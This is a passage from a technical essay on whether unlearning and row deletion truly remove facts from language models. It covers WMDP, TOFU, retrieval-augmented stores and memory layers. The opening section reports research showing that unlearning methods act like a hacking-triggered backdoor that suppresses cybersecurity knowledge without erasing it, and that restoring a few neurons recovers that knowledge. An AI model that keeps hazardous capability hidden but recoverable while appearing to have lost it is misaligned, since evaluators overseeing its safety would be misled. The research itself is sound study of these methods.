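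The unlearning methods that score best on the usual test act like a backdoor triggered by text about hacking. After unlearning, some neurons fire 20 to 100 times as strongly as before on cybersecurity text, but stay weak on other text. Their output is noise that disrupts the computation before the model can form an answer. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal note from 2024, had already described RMU similarly, finding that it fills the model's internal state with "junk" when the text looks hazardous, and that removing the junk mostly made the model coherent again.

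With gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR (a method meant to resist further training), the answer instead seems to form in the middle layers, and the model suppresses it shortly before the output. 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese press report, adds that these methods increased the activity of neurons that already fired on all kinds of text, usually by a factor of 3 to 50, and by up to several hundred with TAR. That would explain why such methods also damage unrelated answers, since those neurons are active there too.

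In some of the models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning moved suppressed answers back into first place. Restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. One objection is that restoring neurons might put the facts themselves back. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, each feed-forward neuron has about 12,000 weights, so 50 neurons have about 600,000, enough to store many facts at 2 bits per weight.

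Another experiment is less open to this objection. Unlearning shifts the model's internal state on cybersecurity questions in one overall direction. When researchers removed only that direction for two unlearning methods, K-FADE and CUT, the share of questions for which the model ranked the right answer first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%. A single direction used for every question can't supply separate answers to hundreds of questions, so those answers must still have been in the weights.

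WMDP probably encourages this kind of hiding. Its forget set contains documents about the subject but not the test questions, so a method that removed exactly the facts in those documents would leave many of the tested facts in the model. A method can get a low score more easily by recognising the whole subject and disrupting it. Infobae reports that the researchers think a method that really erased information might do badly on current tests. They also doubt that a trained model can completely forget cybersecurity facts that were missing from the forget set, and suggest keeping such knowledge separate from the start of training.

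Anthropic and collaborators at AE Studio are trying this with GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), which is closely related to Shilov and colleagues' masking. GRAM adds a group of neurons to every layer for each category of risky knowledge, and training on text from a category updates only that category's group. The results are preliminary, and none of Anthropic's production models use GRAM.

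Ana's request is easier in one respect because it names the fact to delete. The deletion still has to work for other ways of asking about her birthplace, but the method doesn't have to find facts that nobody listed.

### Facts that models lose by accident

Training a model on something new can also make it stop giving facts that nobody tried to delete. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts one after another, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. When each fact came as one statement repeated in two formats, the final model correctly answered only 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts. With 24 varied examples of each fact, it correctly answered 46%.

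They then checked whether the lost facts had left a trace, using the probability p of a standard sentence stating each one:

share kept = (log p_now − log p_before) ÷ (log p_written − log p_before)

Suppose the sentence about Zorvathine has a log-probability of −40 before the model learns it, −10 just afterwards and −19.3 after the model learns the later facts. The share of the log-probability gain kept is then 20.7 ÷ 30, or 69%. The sentence is about 11,000 times less likely than at its peak, but still about a billion times more likely than before the model learned it. In 54 cases from three runs of the repeated-statement training, the model failed every question about a fact, and the median share kept was also 69%.

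Of the wrong answers in those 54 cases, 68.8% were the fact the model had learned last, so the newest fact seems to have been crowding out the others at the output. O'Neill and colleagues note that they measured only one sentence per fact and did not show that anyone could recover the answers. Training on twenty strange statements might also make any strange statement more probable, so it would help to know how much the probability rose for a fact the model never learned.

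One experiment also used a penalty to keep the facts apart. The penalty made each new update use different input directions from the earlier ones, which cut the overlap between updates by more than half. Accuracy on the harder questions about earlier facts was 46.7% with the penalty and 44.4% without it. That difference is too small to show that the penalty helped, so giving updates different input directions evidently doesn't guarantee that the facts stay separate.

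*When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (2026) gives better evidence that lost facts can survive, because the facts came back without further training on them. Palit, Draye and colleagues trained a small transformer on biographies of two groups of invented people, A and B. They split the possible answers (cities, employers and so on) in half, using one half for A and the other for B. They then trained the model only on new people whose answers came from B's half. Its recall of group A collapsed before it had learned the new facts, partly returned as training continued, and later slowly declined again. The new text contained nothing about group A, so the facts that returned must have remained in the weights.

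A small example shows how this can happen. Say that Ana and Tomás belong to group A and everyone in the new text was born in Berlin. These are the model's raw scores for three cities:

| Person and stage | Cádiz | Lugo | Berlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, before | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Ana, during the collapse | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| Tomás, before | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Tomás, during the collapse | 2 | 6 | 7 |

Training has added 6 to Berlin's score for everybody. The model now answers Berlin for both Ana and Tomás, but it still scores Cádiz above Lugo for Ana and Lugo above Cádiz for Tomás. Subtracting 6 from Berlin's score restores both original answers.

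Everybody's scores move together because questions about birthplaces look alike inside the model. Palit and colleagues write the internal vector for each fact as

k_i = √α · μ + √(1 − α) · e_i

where μ is common to all the facts, e_i is particular to one of them, and α sets how much they share. Training on the new facts then moves the hidden state h of every old fact at the rate

dh/dt ≈ −α · (average error on the new facts)

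which doesn't depend on whose fact it is. The effects of the particular parts mostly cancel out.

A normalisation step keeps the hidden state at a fixed length, so a larger common shift leaves less room for what distinguishes one person from another. Answering correctly about the new people eventually requires those distinctions, so training then reduces the shift. Meanwhile, small changes to individual facts keep accumulating and cause the slow decline at the end. When the researchers subtracted the common part from the scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

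Palit and colleagues repeated the experiment with OLMo 2 1B, an ordinary pretrained model, and real facts it had already learned. When they trained it on random statements about invented people, recall of the old facts collapsed and then recovered. When the new facts linked real products to their manufacturers, recall did not recover. The kind of product helps predict the kind of manufacturer, so the common shift stays useful and training never reverses it. Most of the old facts were still stored in the model, and they restored recall of them by removing the strongest single direction from the update to each weight matrix. Removing a random direction of the same size changed nothing.

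The evidence here comes from accidental forgetting in one pretrained model, and the theory from a simplified network, but both fit the results on deliberate unlearning. A method that pushes many similar facts in the same direction will mostly hide them, as K-FADE and CUT seem to have done. To erase a fact, a method has to change what is particular to that fact. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) presents a method designed to do this by filtering out the directions that many texts share. CIR accounted for most of the resistance to relearning in Xiao and colleagues' tests.

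### More facts than neurons

A fact may not have a separate place in the weights for even a precise method to target. According to the theory of superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A feature is any piece of information the network represents, such as a topic or somebody's birthplace. The overlap works as long as few features are active at once.

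Take a layer with only two neurons that stores three birthplaces as directions 120 degrees apart. To read a birthplace, the network multiplies its direction by the current state, entry by entry, adds up the results and treats a negative total as zero. When Ana's birthplace is active, the state is (1, 0), so hers scores 1. The other two come out at −0.5 and count as zero. Three facts fit into two neurons without any confusion. Now delete Ana's by removing everything along her direction, which in this case means silencing the first neuron:

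| Birthplace | Direction | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Tomás's | (−0.5, 0.87) | 1 | 0.75 |
| Lucía's | (−0.5, −0.87) | 1 | 0.75 |

Tomás and Lucía each lose a quarter of their score, and no other linear edit could prevent some loss. Their directions add up to (−1, 0), which is Ana's direction reversed, so any linear change that leaves both of their scores unchanged must also leave hers unchanged. The toy layer used earlier to explain ROME had three coefficients for three people, so a different formula could have left Lucía unaffected. That is not possible in general when there are more facts than coefficients.

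The network could still hide Ana's birthplace without affecting the others by subtracting 1.2 from her score before discarding negative values. The result would always be zero, but the state would still be (1, 0) and would still contain the fact. In *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), a small trained network kept a useful signal below a similar threshold, and restoring one number partly exposed it again. The paper does not claim that unlearning in language models works the same way.

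The damage would be smaller in a large model than in the two-neuron example. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, removing one random direction lowers an unrelated fact's score by about 1/4,096 on average, or 0.02%. Removing 400 random directions lowers it by about 10%. One deletion should therefore do little harm to most facts, but thousands could ruin the model. Related facts don't have random directions, though, so a deletion will mostly harm the facts closest to the deleted one, such as Ana's other details or the birthplaces of people with similar names.

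Researchers disagree about how much superposition there is. The theory became popular because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example, a neuron in an image model, responded to both cat faces and car fronts. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation. He blames the design of that early model and weak tools for studying it, and reports that with ordinary improvements to the design, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer are easy to interpret. An accompanying study that he co-wrote, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), presents neurons as sparse, predictable units with concise descriptions.

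Shone and Dunlap reach a similar view in a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026). A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This doesn't make facts separable, because a neuron with a single clear function can still be used for unrelated facts. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" in prompts about both the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Silencing it to delete the fact about the password cracker would weaken the answer about the Gospel. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

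Their account still makes separating one fact look more feasible than superposition does. If "John" has one neuron with many uses, a developer could leave the neuron's output alone and change only what makes it fire on prompts about password cracking. The same change would have to work for every other neuron that supports the fact.

### Facts from pretraining and facts from fine-tuning

Many of the encouraging results on unlearning come from facts that a model learned in fine-tuning, as in TOFU. Facts from pretraining may be harder to remove, since gradient ascent did more damage when used on them in Li and colleagues' tests.

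Palit and colleagues' experiment suggests why. When they removed the strongest direction from OLMo's updates, the model recalled old, pretrained facts better and the new facts worse. The new facts depended partly on a recent change that many of them shared and that one edit could remove. O'Neill and colleagues cite a similar result from 2026 about ROME and MEMIT: masking under 10% of the edited weights reversed over 70% of the edits that weren't used to choose the mask. Recently added facts seem to depend on a small, shared change to what the model learned earlier, and an unlearning method can score well on TOFU by undoing that change. If the model learned Ana's birthplace in pretraining, there is no such recent change to undo.

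Even so, fine-tuned facts are not easy to delete. Deeb and Roger's methods failed on both fine-tuned birthdays and pretrained facts. 新智元 reports that retraining in their work recovered 88% of the original accuracy.

A good TOFU score therefore shows that a method may be able to undo recent training, which is useful to a company that fine-tuned a model on the wrong customer file. It is weak evidence about whether the method can remove pretrained facts. WMDP tests pretrained knowledge, but it rewards methods that disrupt a whole subject, and there is usually no model without that knowledge to compare with. O'Brien and colleagues' models could provide that comparison for biology. Researchers could apply an unlearning method to the unfiltered model and check whether it then behaves like a filtered one under the same attacks. To test the removal of single facts, they could add invented people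 to one model's pretraining text and leave them out of another's.

### Working out a deleted fact from the others

Suppose a method removes Ana's birthplace perfectly, but the model can still state that Marta Ruiz is her twin and that Marta was born in Cádiz. Anyone who asks about both facts can work out where Ana was born, and so can a model that writes out its reasoning.

Breaking this chain requires deleting either the fact that the two are twins or Marta's birthplace. Marta hasn't asked for any deletion, and the fact that they are twins may matter to other people. Each additional chain requires at least one more deletion unless it depends on a fact that has already been deleted. The model may also be able to deduce some of the deleted facts from others, which would require further deletions.

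Often there is no strict chain, only clues. Suppose Ana is equally likely to come from any of 200 cities, so Cádiz starts at 0.5%. The model knows that she went to primary school in Cádiz. If 70% of people born there go to school there, and 0.2% of people born elsewhere do, the probability becomes

0.005 × 0.7 ÷ (0.005 × 0.7 + 0.995 × 0.002) ≈ 0.64

A second, independent clue can make her birthplace nearly certain. If the model also stores the fact that her older brother was born in Cádiz, and people born in Cádiz are 160 times as likely as people born elsewhere to have an older brother born there, the probability that she was born in Cádiz rises to over 99%. No single remaining fact is enough to reveal her birthplace, so it isn't obvious which one to delete, and deleting all of them would remove much of the model's information about her family.

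A retrained reference that had never read the sentence about Ana's birthplace could make the same deductions, so the unlearning has succeeded by the usual definition, although Ana would probably disagree. An evaluator who ignores deduction can also wrongly conclude that the weights still store a fact that the model has only worked out. Deeb and Roger guard against this error by requiring the facts to be unrelated. Deleting a fact from a database also leaves room for deduction, because Marta's row remains after Ana's is deleted.

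### What would count against the pessimistic reading

The pessimistic reading is that a pretrained fact can't be removed from the weights by itself. Either it survives in some hidden form or other facts are lost with it. Shone and Dunlap did not prove that complete removal is impossible, as Inc. Russia notes in its report on their study. Nine of their 23 models no longer ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they once got right. Those models may have lost the knowledge, perhaps along with much else, or it may be more thoroughly hidden.

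Other results are evidence against the strongest version of this claim. The slow decline in Palit and colleagues' experiments shows that weights do lose individual facts, although this took training on other material and nobody chose which facts would be lost. Guo and colleagues found that an edit's robustness depends heavily on how the components to edit are chosen, and that edits to the lookup stage were the hardest to undo. Some of Xiao and colleagues' combinations with CIR kept accuracy on held-out biology questions close to chance.

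Tiny networks allow a more direct check. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) tests gradient ascent and two other methods on a two-layer network trained on a logical formula. Each concept the network stores is visible as a pattern of positive weights. Pretrained language models are much harder to read, but if Cammarata and his colleagues are right about neurons, it may become practical to inspect these models in a similar way.

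Until then, the most convincing result would be a model that has unlearned a set of unrelated pretrained facts and reveals them no more often than a model that never learned them. It should pass the retraining test, and also pass after researchers remove the common shift that unlearning produced. They should measure that shift on questions about other people, so that removing it can't supply Ana's answer. The model's answers about the nearest neighbours, in Ana's case her occupation and Lucía's birthplace, should be intact. A model unlearned with CIR is an obvious candidate.

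## What does a model still know after a row is deleted?

Deleting a row sidesteps the difficulty of separating one fact from the rest of the weights, because it leaves the weights alone. Whether the model still knows the fact afterwards depends on what those weights and the remaining rows contain. Write the probability that a model answers "Cádiz" when someone asks where Ana Ruiz was born as

p = F(W, S)

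where W is the weights and S is the store. Deleting Ana's row turns S into a smaller store S′ and does nothing to W. The standard of comparison is F(W*, S*), where W* is the weights of a model trained without the fact in any form, and S* is a store built without it. The gap between the two splits exactly into two parts:

F(W, S′) − F(W*, S*) = [F(W, S′) − F(W*, S′)] + [F(W*, S′) − F(W*, S*)]

The two brackets are the contributions of the weights, W, and of whatever remains in the store, respectively. A developer can reduce the second to zero by deleting more rows, but changing the store doesn't alter W. Deleting a row is therefore equivalent to the model never having had the fact only if the weights never learned it, no other row yields it, and no copy derived from the deleted row survives.

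Suppose two models have identical stores. The first is an ordinary model that read Ana's interview in pretraining and got its store afterwards. The second had its store from the start, and its training kept her birthplace out of the weights. Both give "Cádiz" a probability of 0.99 whenever a lookup finds it. Without a lookup, the first gives it 0.60 and the second gives it 0.005, the chance level for 200 equally likely cities.

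| What the store contains | Weights that learned the fact | Weights that never did |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's row | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| No row for Ana's birthplace, but another that calls "A. Ruiz, translator" a native of Cádiz | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Neither row, but a saved summary about "Ana Ruiz, a translator from Cádiz" | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| None of these | 0.60 | 0.005 |

As long as any rows in the store still lead to Cádiz, a model that also has the fact in its weights gives the same answer as one that doesn't, because the lookup hides what the weights alone would produce. Their answers differ only after all those rows are deleted, at which point no further row deletion can remove the fact that remains in the first model's weights.

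Lucía Ruiz was also born in Cádiz, but her record isn't a copy of Ana's, so a store built without Ana's birthplace would still contain it. If a tolerant lookup returns Lucía's record when someone asks about Ana, the reference model would make the same mistake, so the deletion still meets the usual standard.

### Asking with the store switched off

Raeesi and Roed asked the publicly released 382-million-parameter LMLM each question in three states: before the deletion (FULL), after it (DEL-ON), and after it with the lookup switched off (DEL-OFF). They count a right answer in DEL-OFF as parametric leakage, since no record could have supplied it. If the answer is right in DEL-ON but wrong in DEL-OFF, they attribute it to retrieval.

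They used the database released with the model and twelve small ones they built about countries, politicians and sports. For each fact, they deleted every record that stated it under any listed alias, then asked about it in six wordings. They counted each wording as a separate deletion, so the 2,038 facts made 12,228 deletions. With the lookup off, the model gave the deleted answer in 14 cases (0.11%).

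This is much better evidence than a fall in the model's average scores, because it follows individual facts. But 0.11% is probably too low an estimate of what the weights hold. Raeesi and Roed count a reply as correct only if it matches the right answer exactly, and with the lookup off, some replies seem to have contained the answer among other words. In one of the country databases, when the model was given the start of a text to continue, its replies contained 18% of the right answer's words on average, though none matched exactly. Across all the tests, the average is a little under 4%. Some of that overlap will come from guesses and common words.

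The model also seems to have answered right after a failed lookup. In Raeesi and Roed's example of a leak, the lookup returns "unknown" and the model gives the answer anyway. A model may be less likely to state a fact right after "unknown" than when continuing plain text. Zhao and colleagues' LMLM of this size still completed over a third of the T-REx statements with its database off, although some of those were guessable.

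Only 100 of the facts came from the released database. None of them leaked, but the true leak rate could still be as high as about 3%. Raeesi and Roed also did no further training, so they would have missed any fact stored too weakly in the weights to appear in the model's answers but strongly enough to be relearned quickly. Even so, a leak rate of a few per cent would be low, and the result supports the claim that this kind of pretraining keeps most individual facts out of the weights. The result covers only one small model. Asking an ordinary model of the same size the same questions would have provided a useful comparison.

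### A table the backbone grew up with

When Cheng and colleagues trained Engram, the backbone could also learn facts, because it was trained on the same text with the ordinary training loss. In their main model, the backbone has about 21 billion parameters and the table has 5.7 billion. They later switched off the lookup in the trained model. Cai and colleagues say that factual performance then fell severely, while the model largely kept its ability to use information in the prompt. Any factual accuracy that remained must have come from the backbone.

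Facts the model loses when the table is switched off may still be stored in the backbone. Switching off the table removes every row, including those that help the model recognise a name such as "Princess of Wales", and the backbone never trained without them. A backbone that had stored Ana's birthplace might fail to produce it because it no longer received a usable vector for "Ana Ruiz". The remaining accuracy is therefore a lower bound on what the backbone stores, and the drop in accuracy may overstate how much was stored only in the rows.

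Cheng and colleagues also trained a model with the same backbone design and a table more than three times as large, at 18.5 billion parameters. Accuracy rose from 50.7% to 51.8% on TriviaQA and from 19.4% to 21.2% on PopQA. Such small gains from a much larger table could mean that the rows don't hold most individual facts, but they could equally mean that the larger table needed more training, as Cheng and colleagues think.

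Cai and colleagues ran a narrower version of the switch-off test. They edited facts in LongCat-Flash-Lite, a model with a similar table, then disabled only the changes they had made to the rows for the fact in question. The model went back to favouring the original answer on average, while disabling the same number of unrelated changes made no difference, so the changed rows were clearly responsible for the new answer. Somebody who wants to delete a learned fact also needs to know whether the old answer comes from the original rows or from the backbone. This test can't settle that, because disabling the changes puts the original rows back into use.

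### Deleting only what somebody added

A deletion is easier to interpret when the fact was not already in the model's weights. *Engram Injection* (Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues, 2026) attached separate memory units to a frozen 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Despite the name, the units are unrelated to DeepSeek's table. Each unit stores a fact and has a key, and the system selects units by how closely their keys resemble the question. The researchers added facts about TOFU's fictitious authors and then removed the units for some of them.

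| Stage | Recall of facts to be forgotten | Recall of facts to be kept |
|---|---|---|
| Before adding any units | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| After adding them | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| After removing the units to be forgotten | 0.01 | 0.97 |

This deletion is about as clean as a deletion can be because Qwen's weights contained nothing about these authors and stayed frozen throughout, so removing the units returned the model to its original state. Li's written rows also leave the backbone unchanged, so deleting them can't remove anything stored in the backbone.

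Medical exam questions give the opposite result. In *Agentic Unlearning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a medical model with 8 billion parameters an external memory and tried to make it forget a set of questions from MedQA, a benchmark of about 10,000 multiple-choice questions from professional board exams. The model answered 89.3% of those questions correctly before any deletion, 85.7% after they were deleted from the memory alone, and 73.0% after the weights were changed as well. Even with no memory attached, the model had scored 78.4% on MedQA, so its weights already held most of the relevant knowledge. The figures need some caution because one row of results appears unchanged for two forget sets of different sizes, but the pattern is what one would expect when the weights have already learned the facts.

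Siavoshian and colleagues ran a separate test on facts that Qwen did know. They gave it the current time as a set of numbers and trained it to prefer the old answer before a certain date and a new answer after it. The new answer was more probable in 96% to 100% of cases after that date, and the old answer was more probable in 99% of cases when they set the clock earlier. The training was designed to produce this result, but it shows that a model can reliably learn a replacement and still hold the original, which it returns to when given an earlier date.

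A database handles updates to facts more reliably than adapters do. In a stricter test, the model had to write out the right answer both before and after an update, with a time gap left out of its training. Looking up dated records succeeded on all 62 pairs of questions, while both versions that stored the facts in adapters failed on every pair.

### Other rows that lead to the same answer

With the lookup on, Raeesi and Roed's LMLM still gave some of the deleted answers. How many depended on what else was in the database:

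| Database | Contents | Deleted answers still given (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Released with the model | 54.6 million records from Wikipedia | 0.7 |
| Base | one plain record per fact | 3.7 |
| Alias | facts stored only under alternative names | 6.2 |
| Collision | added records with similar subjects but different answers | 7.2 |
| Noise | added records that lead to the same answer | 13.6 |

In one example from the Noise group, the record that gives Washington, D.C. as the capital of the United States was deleted. Another record, which gives the same city as the seat of government of the "Government of United States", remained and supplied the answer. The second record expresses the same fact in other words, so a store built without that fact would not contain either record. Other remaining records may be more like Lucía's, and the rates don't separate the two kinds.

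Raeesi and Roed point out that the lookup returned a listed alias of the deleted record in almost none of these cases. They also prove that this must be so whenever the deletion catches every alias and the model can't answer from its weights alone. The result therefore confirms that they deleted thoroughly, but it is weak evidence of where the answers came from. The answers disappear when the lookup is off and are most common where the most records share a value, which is stronger evidence of their source.

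The results behind these averages vary widely. On the Noise database about politicians, the model failed almost every question even before the deletion, so there were almost no correct answers that could survive it. Leaving that database out raises the Noise figure to about 20%. For countries alone, the figure was between 23% and 46%, depending on the wording.

One of the audit's settings probably increases these rates. When no record reaches the similarity threshold of 0.6, Raeesi and Roed's program returns the closest record anyway, even though each of their own databases has only about 100 to 240 facts. The original LMLM inserts "unknown" instead. With a stricter lookup, the model would presumably give fewer deleted answers, but its ordinary accuracy would also fall somewhat.

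After a deletion, the model can also give a false answer based on a neighbouring record. When the capital of the United States was deleted from a Collision database, the model retrieved the record for the largest city and answered "New York City". Similarly, if Ana's birthplace is deleted but the store still records that she lives in Seville, the model might start telling people that she was born there.

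Raeesi and Roed suggest deleting every record whose vector lies within some distance of the target's. That would delete a record that calls Ana a native of Cádiz, but it might also delete Lucía's birthplace, and the developer would again be damaging neighbouring facts. Their other suggestion seems better. It is to keep one record for each fact and store alternative names as pointers to it, so that deleting the record disables all of them at once. But whoever fills the database must notice when two phrasings state the same fact.

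Siavoshian and colleagues' memory units carry a similar risk. Their system gives each unit a share of the total weight,

share of unit a = exp(s_a / T) ÷ Σ exp(s_k / T)

where s_a is the similarity between the question and unit a's key, T is a setting, and the sum runs over all the units. Suppose the bank holds one unit for Ana and one for Lucía, with similarities of 0.9 and 0.6 to a question about Ana, and T is 0.1. Ana's unit gets a share of 0.95 and Lucía's gets 0.05. The shares have to add up to 1, so once Ana's unit has gone, Lucía's gets all of it. Recall of the deleted authors was still only 0.01, perhaps because the remaining authors had different details.

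In a table of learned rows, rewording a prompt can reveal a deleted fact, just as a neighbouring record can, because it sends the model to different rows. Cai and colleagues changed only the rows that the model reads at the subject's name for one phrasing. The new answer appeared for 99.0% of the original prompts but only 59.1% of paraphrases. When they included several wordings and solved for all the changes together, success on paraphrases rose to 97.0%. About 2% of the paraphrases reached none of the changed rows, and those accounted for half of the remaining failures. These edits replaced facts rather than deleting them, but a deletion that covered only one phrasing would probably miss paraphrases in the same way.

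### Rows that later training restores

A developer can remove a fact from a row and still get it back if other facts keep training that row. Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026), in *When Forgotten Facts Return*, studied this in knowledge-graph embeddings, which search and recommendation systems use to rank facts. A knowledge graph is a collection of facts in the same three-part form as Ana's table. The embedding gives each entity and each relation a row of numbers, and scores a fact by how well its three rows fit together. In a common version called TransE, leaving out a rescaling step, the score is

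distance = ‖Ana + born in − Cádiz‖

where each name stands for its row and the bars add up the absolute differences. A short distance means that the model believes the fact. No row holds Ana's birthplace by itself, and her row also has to fit everything else the graph records about her.

Suppose each row holds two numbers. Ana is (1, 2), "born in" is (3, 0) and Cádiz is (4, 2). Ana plus "born in" equals Cádiz, so her birthplace has a distance of 0. If "works as" is (0, −1) and "translator" is (1, 1), her occupation also has a distance of 0. To remove her birthplace from the model, a developer moves Ana's row to (1, 5). This raises the distance for Cádiz to 3, but it does the same for "translator", which is still true and was not meant to be deleted. The next round of ordinary training includes her occupation and brings its distance back to 0 by returning her row to (1, 2). This also restores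 her birthplace to distance 0, although the training data did not include it.

Fazel and colleagues tested whether deleted facts return with further training on two public graphs. They applied existing unlearning methods to 10% of the training facts, then continued training on other true facts, as a user would when the graph grows. Even a model retrained without the deleted facts recovers some of them after this extra training, because facts in a graph help to predict one another. They therefore gave the retrained model the same extra training and counted only the recovery that exceeded its own.

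On a graph of 14,541 entities, the GraphDPO method at first ranked the deleted facts nearly as low as the reference did. With further training, its excess recovery reached 76% of the gap between the original model and the reference. This was the worst result among 48 training set-ups, but none of them involved an attacker or the deleted facts. An evaluator who tested the model only right after the deletion would have missed this recovery. Fazel and colleagues' own method predicts how later training will move the rows and favours changes that training is least likely to undo. It cut the excess recovery to 37.5%, which is still substantial.

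All of these methods edit rows that many facts share. Deleting Ana's row outright would remove her birthplace for good, along with everything else about her. Learned Engram rows pose a similar problem, because the rows for "Ana Ruiz" also serve her occupation. If a developer changes them and later trains the model on reviews of her translations, the training may well restore part of what the change removed. Training doesn't alter database records, so a deleted record comes back only if somebody enters it again, for example by rebuilding the database from the original documents.

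### Copies made from the row

An assistant that remembers earlier conversations usually stores more than the conversations themselves. Wang and colleagues describe a memory that also holds summaries, reflections and knowledge-graph entries, which the assistant writes from the raw text. Suppose the assistant reads Ana's interview and a conference programme, and writes the summary "Ana Ruiz, a translator from Cádiz, speaks on Friday". If someone then deletes the interview, the summary still contains her birthplace.

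Their remedy is to record what came from what. For a set D of memories to be deleted, they define

Dep(D) = every summary, reflection or graph entry that can be traced back to a memory in D

In the formal version of their rule, the system deletes all of Dep(D), which would remove Friday's talk as well as Ana's birthplace. The procedure they describe, however, counts how many sources each derived item has and removes only items with no source left. For the others, it lowers the count or marks them as outdated. The summary about Ana still has the conference programme as a source, so the system may keep it with "Cádiz" in it.

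A memory built without the interview would contain neither result. It would contain the summary the assistant would have written from the programme alone, "Ana Ruiz, a translator, speaks on Friday". The sure way to get that summary is to write it again from the remaining sources, then do the same for anything written from the old summary. This takes more computation than deleting a row, but far less than retraining a model.

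In Wang and colleagues' test of a working assistant, the share of searches that found a deleted entry fell from 100% to 0%, while the entries meant to be kept stayed available. An item with several sources could still state the fact, even if searches no longer find the deleted entry.

New copies can also come from the weights. Wang and colleagues call it "backflow" when the model produces a deleted fact from its weights and the assistant saves the reply as a new memory. Their system keeps a list of deleted memories' identifiers so that no search returns those memories, but the saved reply would have a new identifier that isn't on the list. For the model whose weights give "Cádiz" a probability of 0.60, a single request for a short biography of Ana could put her birthplace back in the store. Wang and colleagues therefore also train the weights to give uninformative answers about whatever someone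 has deleted, which brings back all the difficulties of unlearning.

Later training can also put facts from the rows into the model's weights. Developers often fine-tune models on saved conversations, and those conversations will contain facts that the model looked up. An LMLM keeps these facts out of its weights because its training masks the looked-up values, so every later round of training needs the same masking. If one round omits the masking and Ana's birthplace appears often enough in the data, the model may learn it, and deleting her row will no longer be enough to remove it.

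### Avoiding the problem and solving it

If a model hasn't been trained yet, keeping facts out of its weights may be enough. Ana has no reason to care whether a developer removed her birthplace from the weights or never put it there. The developer can still miss a record or an old summary, but people can search that data and correct the mistake later. Someone who overlooks the row about "A. Ruiz" in March can delete it in April without changing anything else, whereas a fact that gets into the weights is harder to remove.

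The claim that the weights never learned the fact is the weak point, because searching the store cannot confirm it. The evidence for it comes from how the developer trained the model and from tests with the lookup off. Those tests are encouraging for a small LMLM but much less so for Engram, whose training did nothing to keep facts out of the backbone. Any model that relies on annotation will also have some facts in its weights because the annotation skipped them.

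None of these designs offers a way to remove a fact that is already in the weights. Attaching a database to an existing model, as Zhao and colleagues did with Llama, changes only S, so W still gives "Cádiz" a probability of 0.60.

The developer could still use the store to override the weights, by replacing the city in Ana's row with "unknown" and training the model to rely on its lookups. The model would then not give her birthplace. This may satisfy some requests, but it suppresses the fact rather than deleting it, because anyone who can run the model with its lookup switched off gets the 0.60 back. It also requires keeping a permanent row that names Ana and the detail she wanted deleted.

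## What can be done for models already trained?

If a developer overrides Ana's birthplace with a permanent row, the model's weights still give "Cádiz" a probability of 0.60. Retraining costs too much for one request, and nobody has yet shown that unlearning removes a single pretrained fact completely. The other options give the finished model a memory for new facts, an edit that changes an answer, or a filter in front of the whole system. These can be useful, but they leave the old weights largely unchanged.

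### Fitting a memory to a finished model

Memory layers hold a large table of vectors and read only a few rows at each token. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) used a memory layer to teach a model new facts without disturbing the old ones. Their 1.3-billion-parameter model had a table of a million rows in place of one of its 22 feed-forward layers from pretraining onwards.

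Restricting training to the table was not enough. When Lin and colleagues updated every row that the new text used, the model still lost old knowledge, probably because some of those rows help with grammar or with a whole subject. They therefore updated only the rows that the new text reads unusually often. The score for row i is

score(i) = (reads of row i ÷ all reads in the batch) · log((N + 1) / (n_i + 1))

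where N is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text and n_i is how many of those batches read row i. Search engines use the same formula, called TF-IDF, to find the words that distinguish a document.

Suppose a batch of sentences about Ana makes 10,000 reads, and N is 1,000. One row gets 200 of those reads, but 900 of the ordinary batches also use it, so it scores 0.002. Another row gets only 100, but just four ordinary batches use it, so it scores 0.053. Training would favour the second row, which is more likely to be specific to Ana.

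Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, updating only the 500 highest-scoring rows at each step. Its score on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions, then fell by 11%, compared with 71% for a model trained with an adapter and 89% for one with all its weights trained. They used the best optimiser for each method, but updating only the selected rows also caused less forgetting when all three methods used the same one.

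An operator with an ordinary model has no such table and must fit one. Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, did this with Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a finished model with half a billion parameters. They discarded three feed-forward layers, put untrained memory layers in their place, and trained those on general conversations until the model recovered. They also proposed another way to choose rows:

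score(i) = p_new(i) · log(p_new(i) / p_ordinary(i))

Here p_new is the row's share of all reads in the new text. For p_ordinary, they counted how many batches of ordinary text read the row at all, and divided that by the total of these counts for all rows. They published their results only as graphs, but the same four researchers give figures in a later study, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*. There, p_ordinary is the row's share of all reads in ordinary text. The study compares replacing the three layers with keeping them and adding the memory's output:

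output = FF(h) + α · memory(h)

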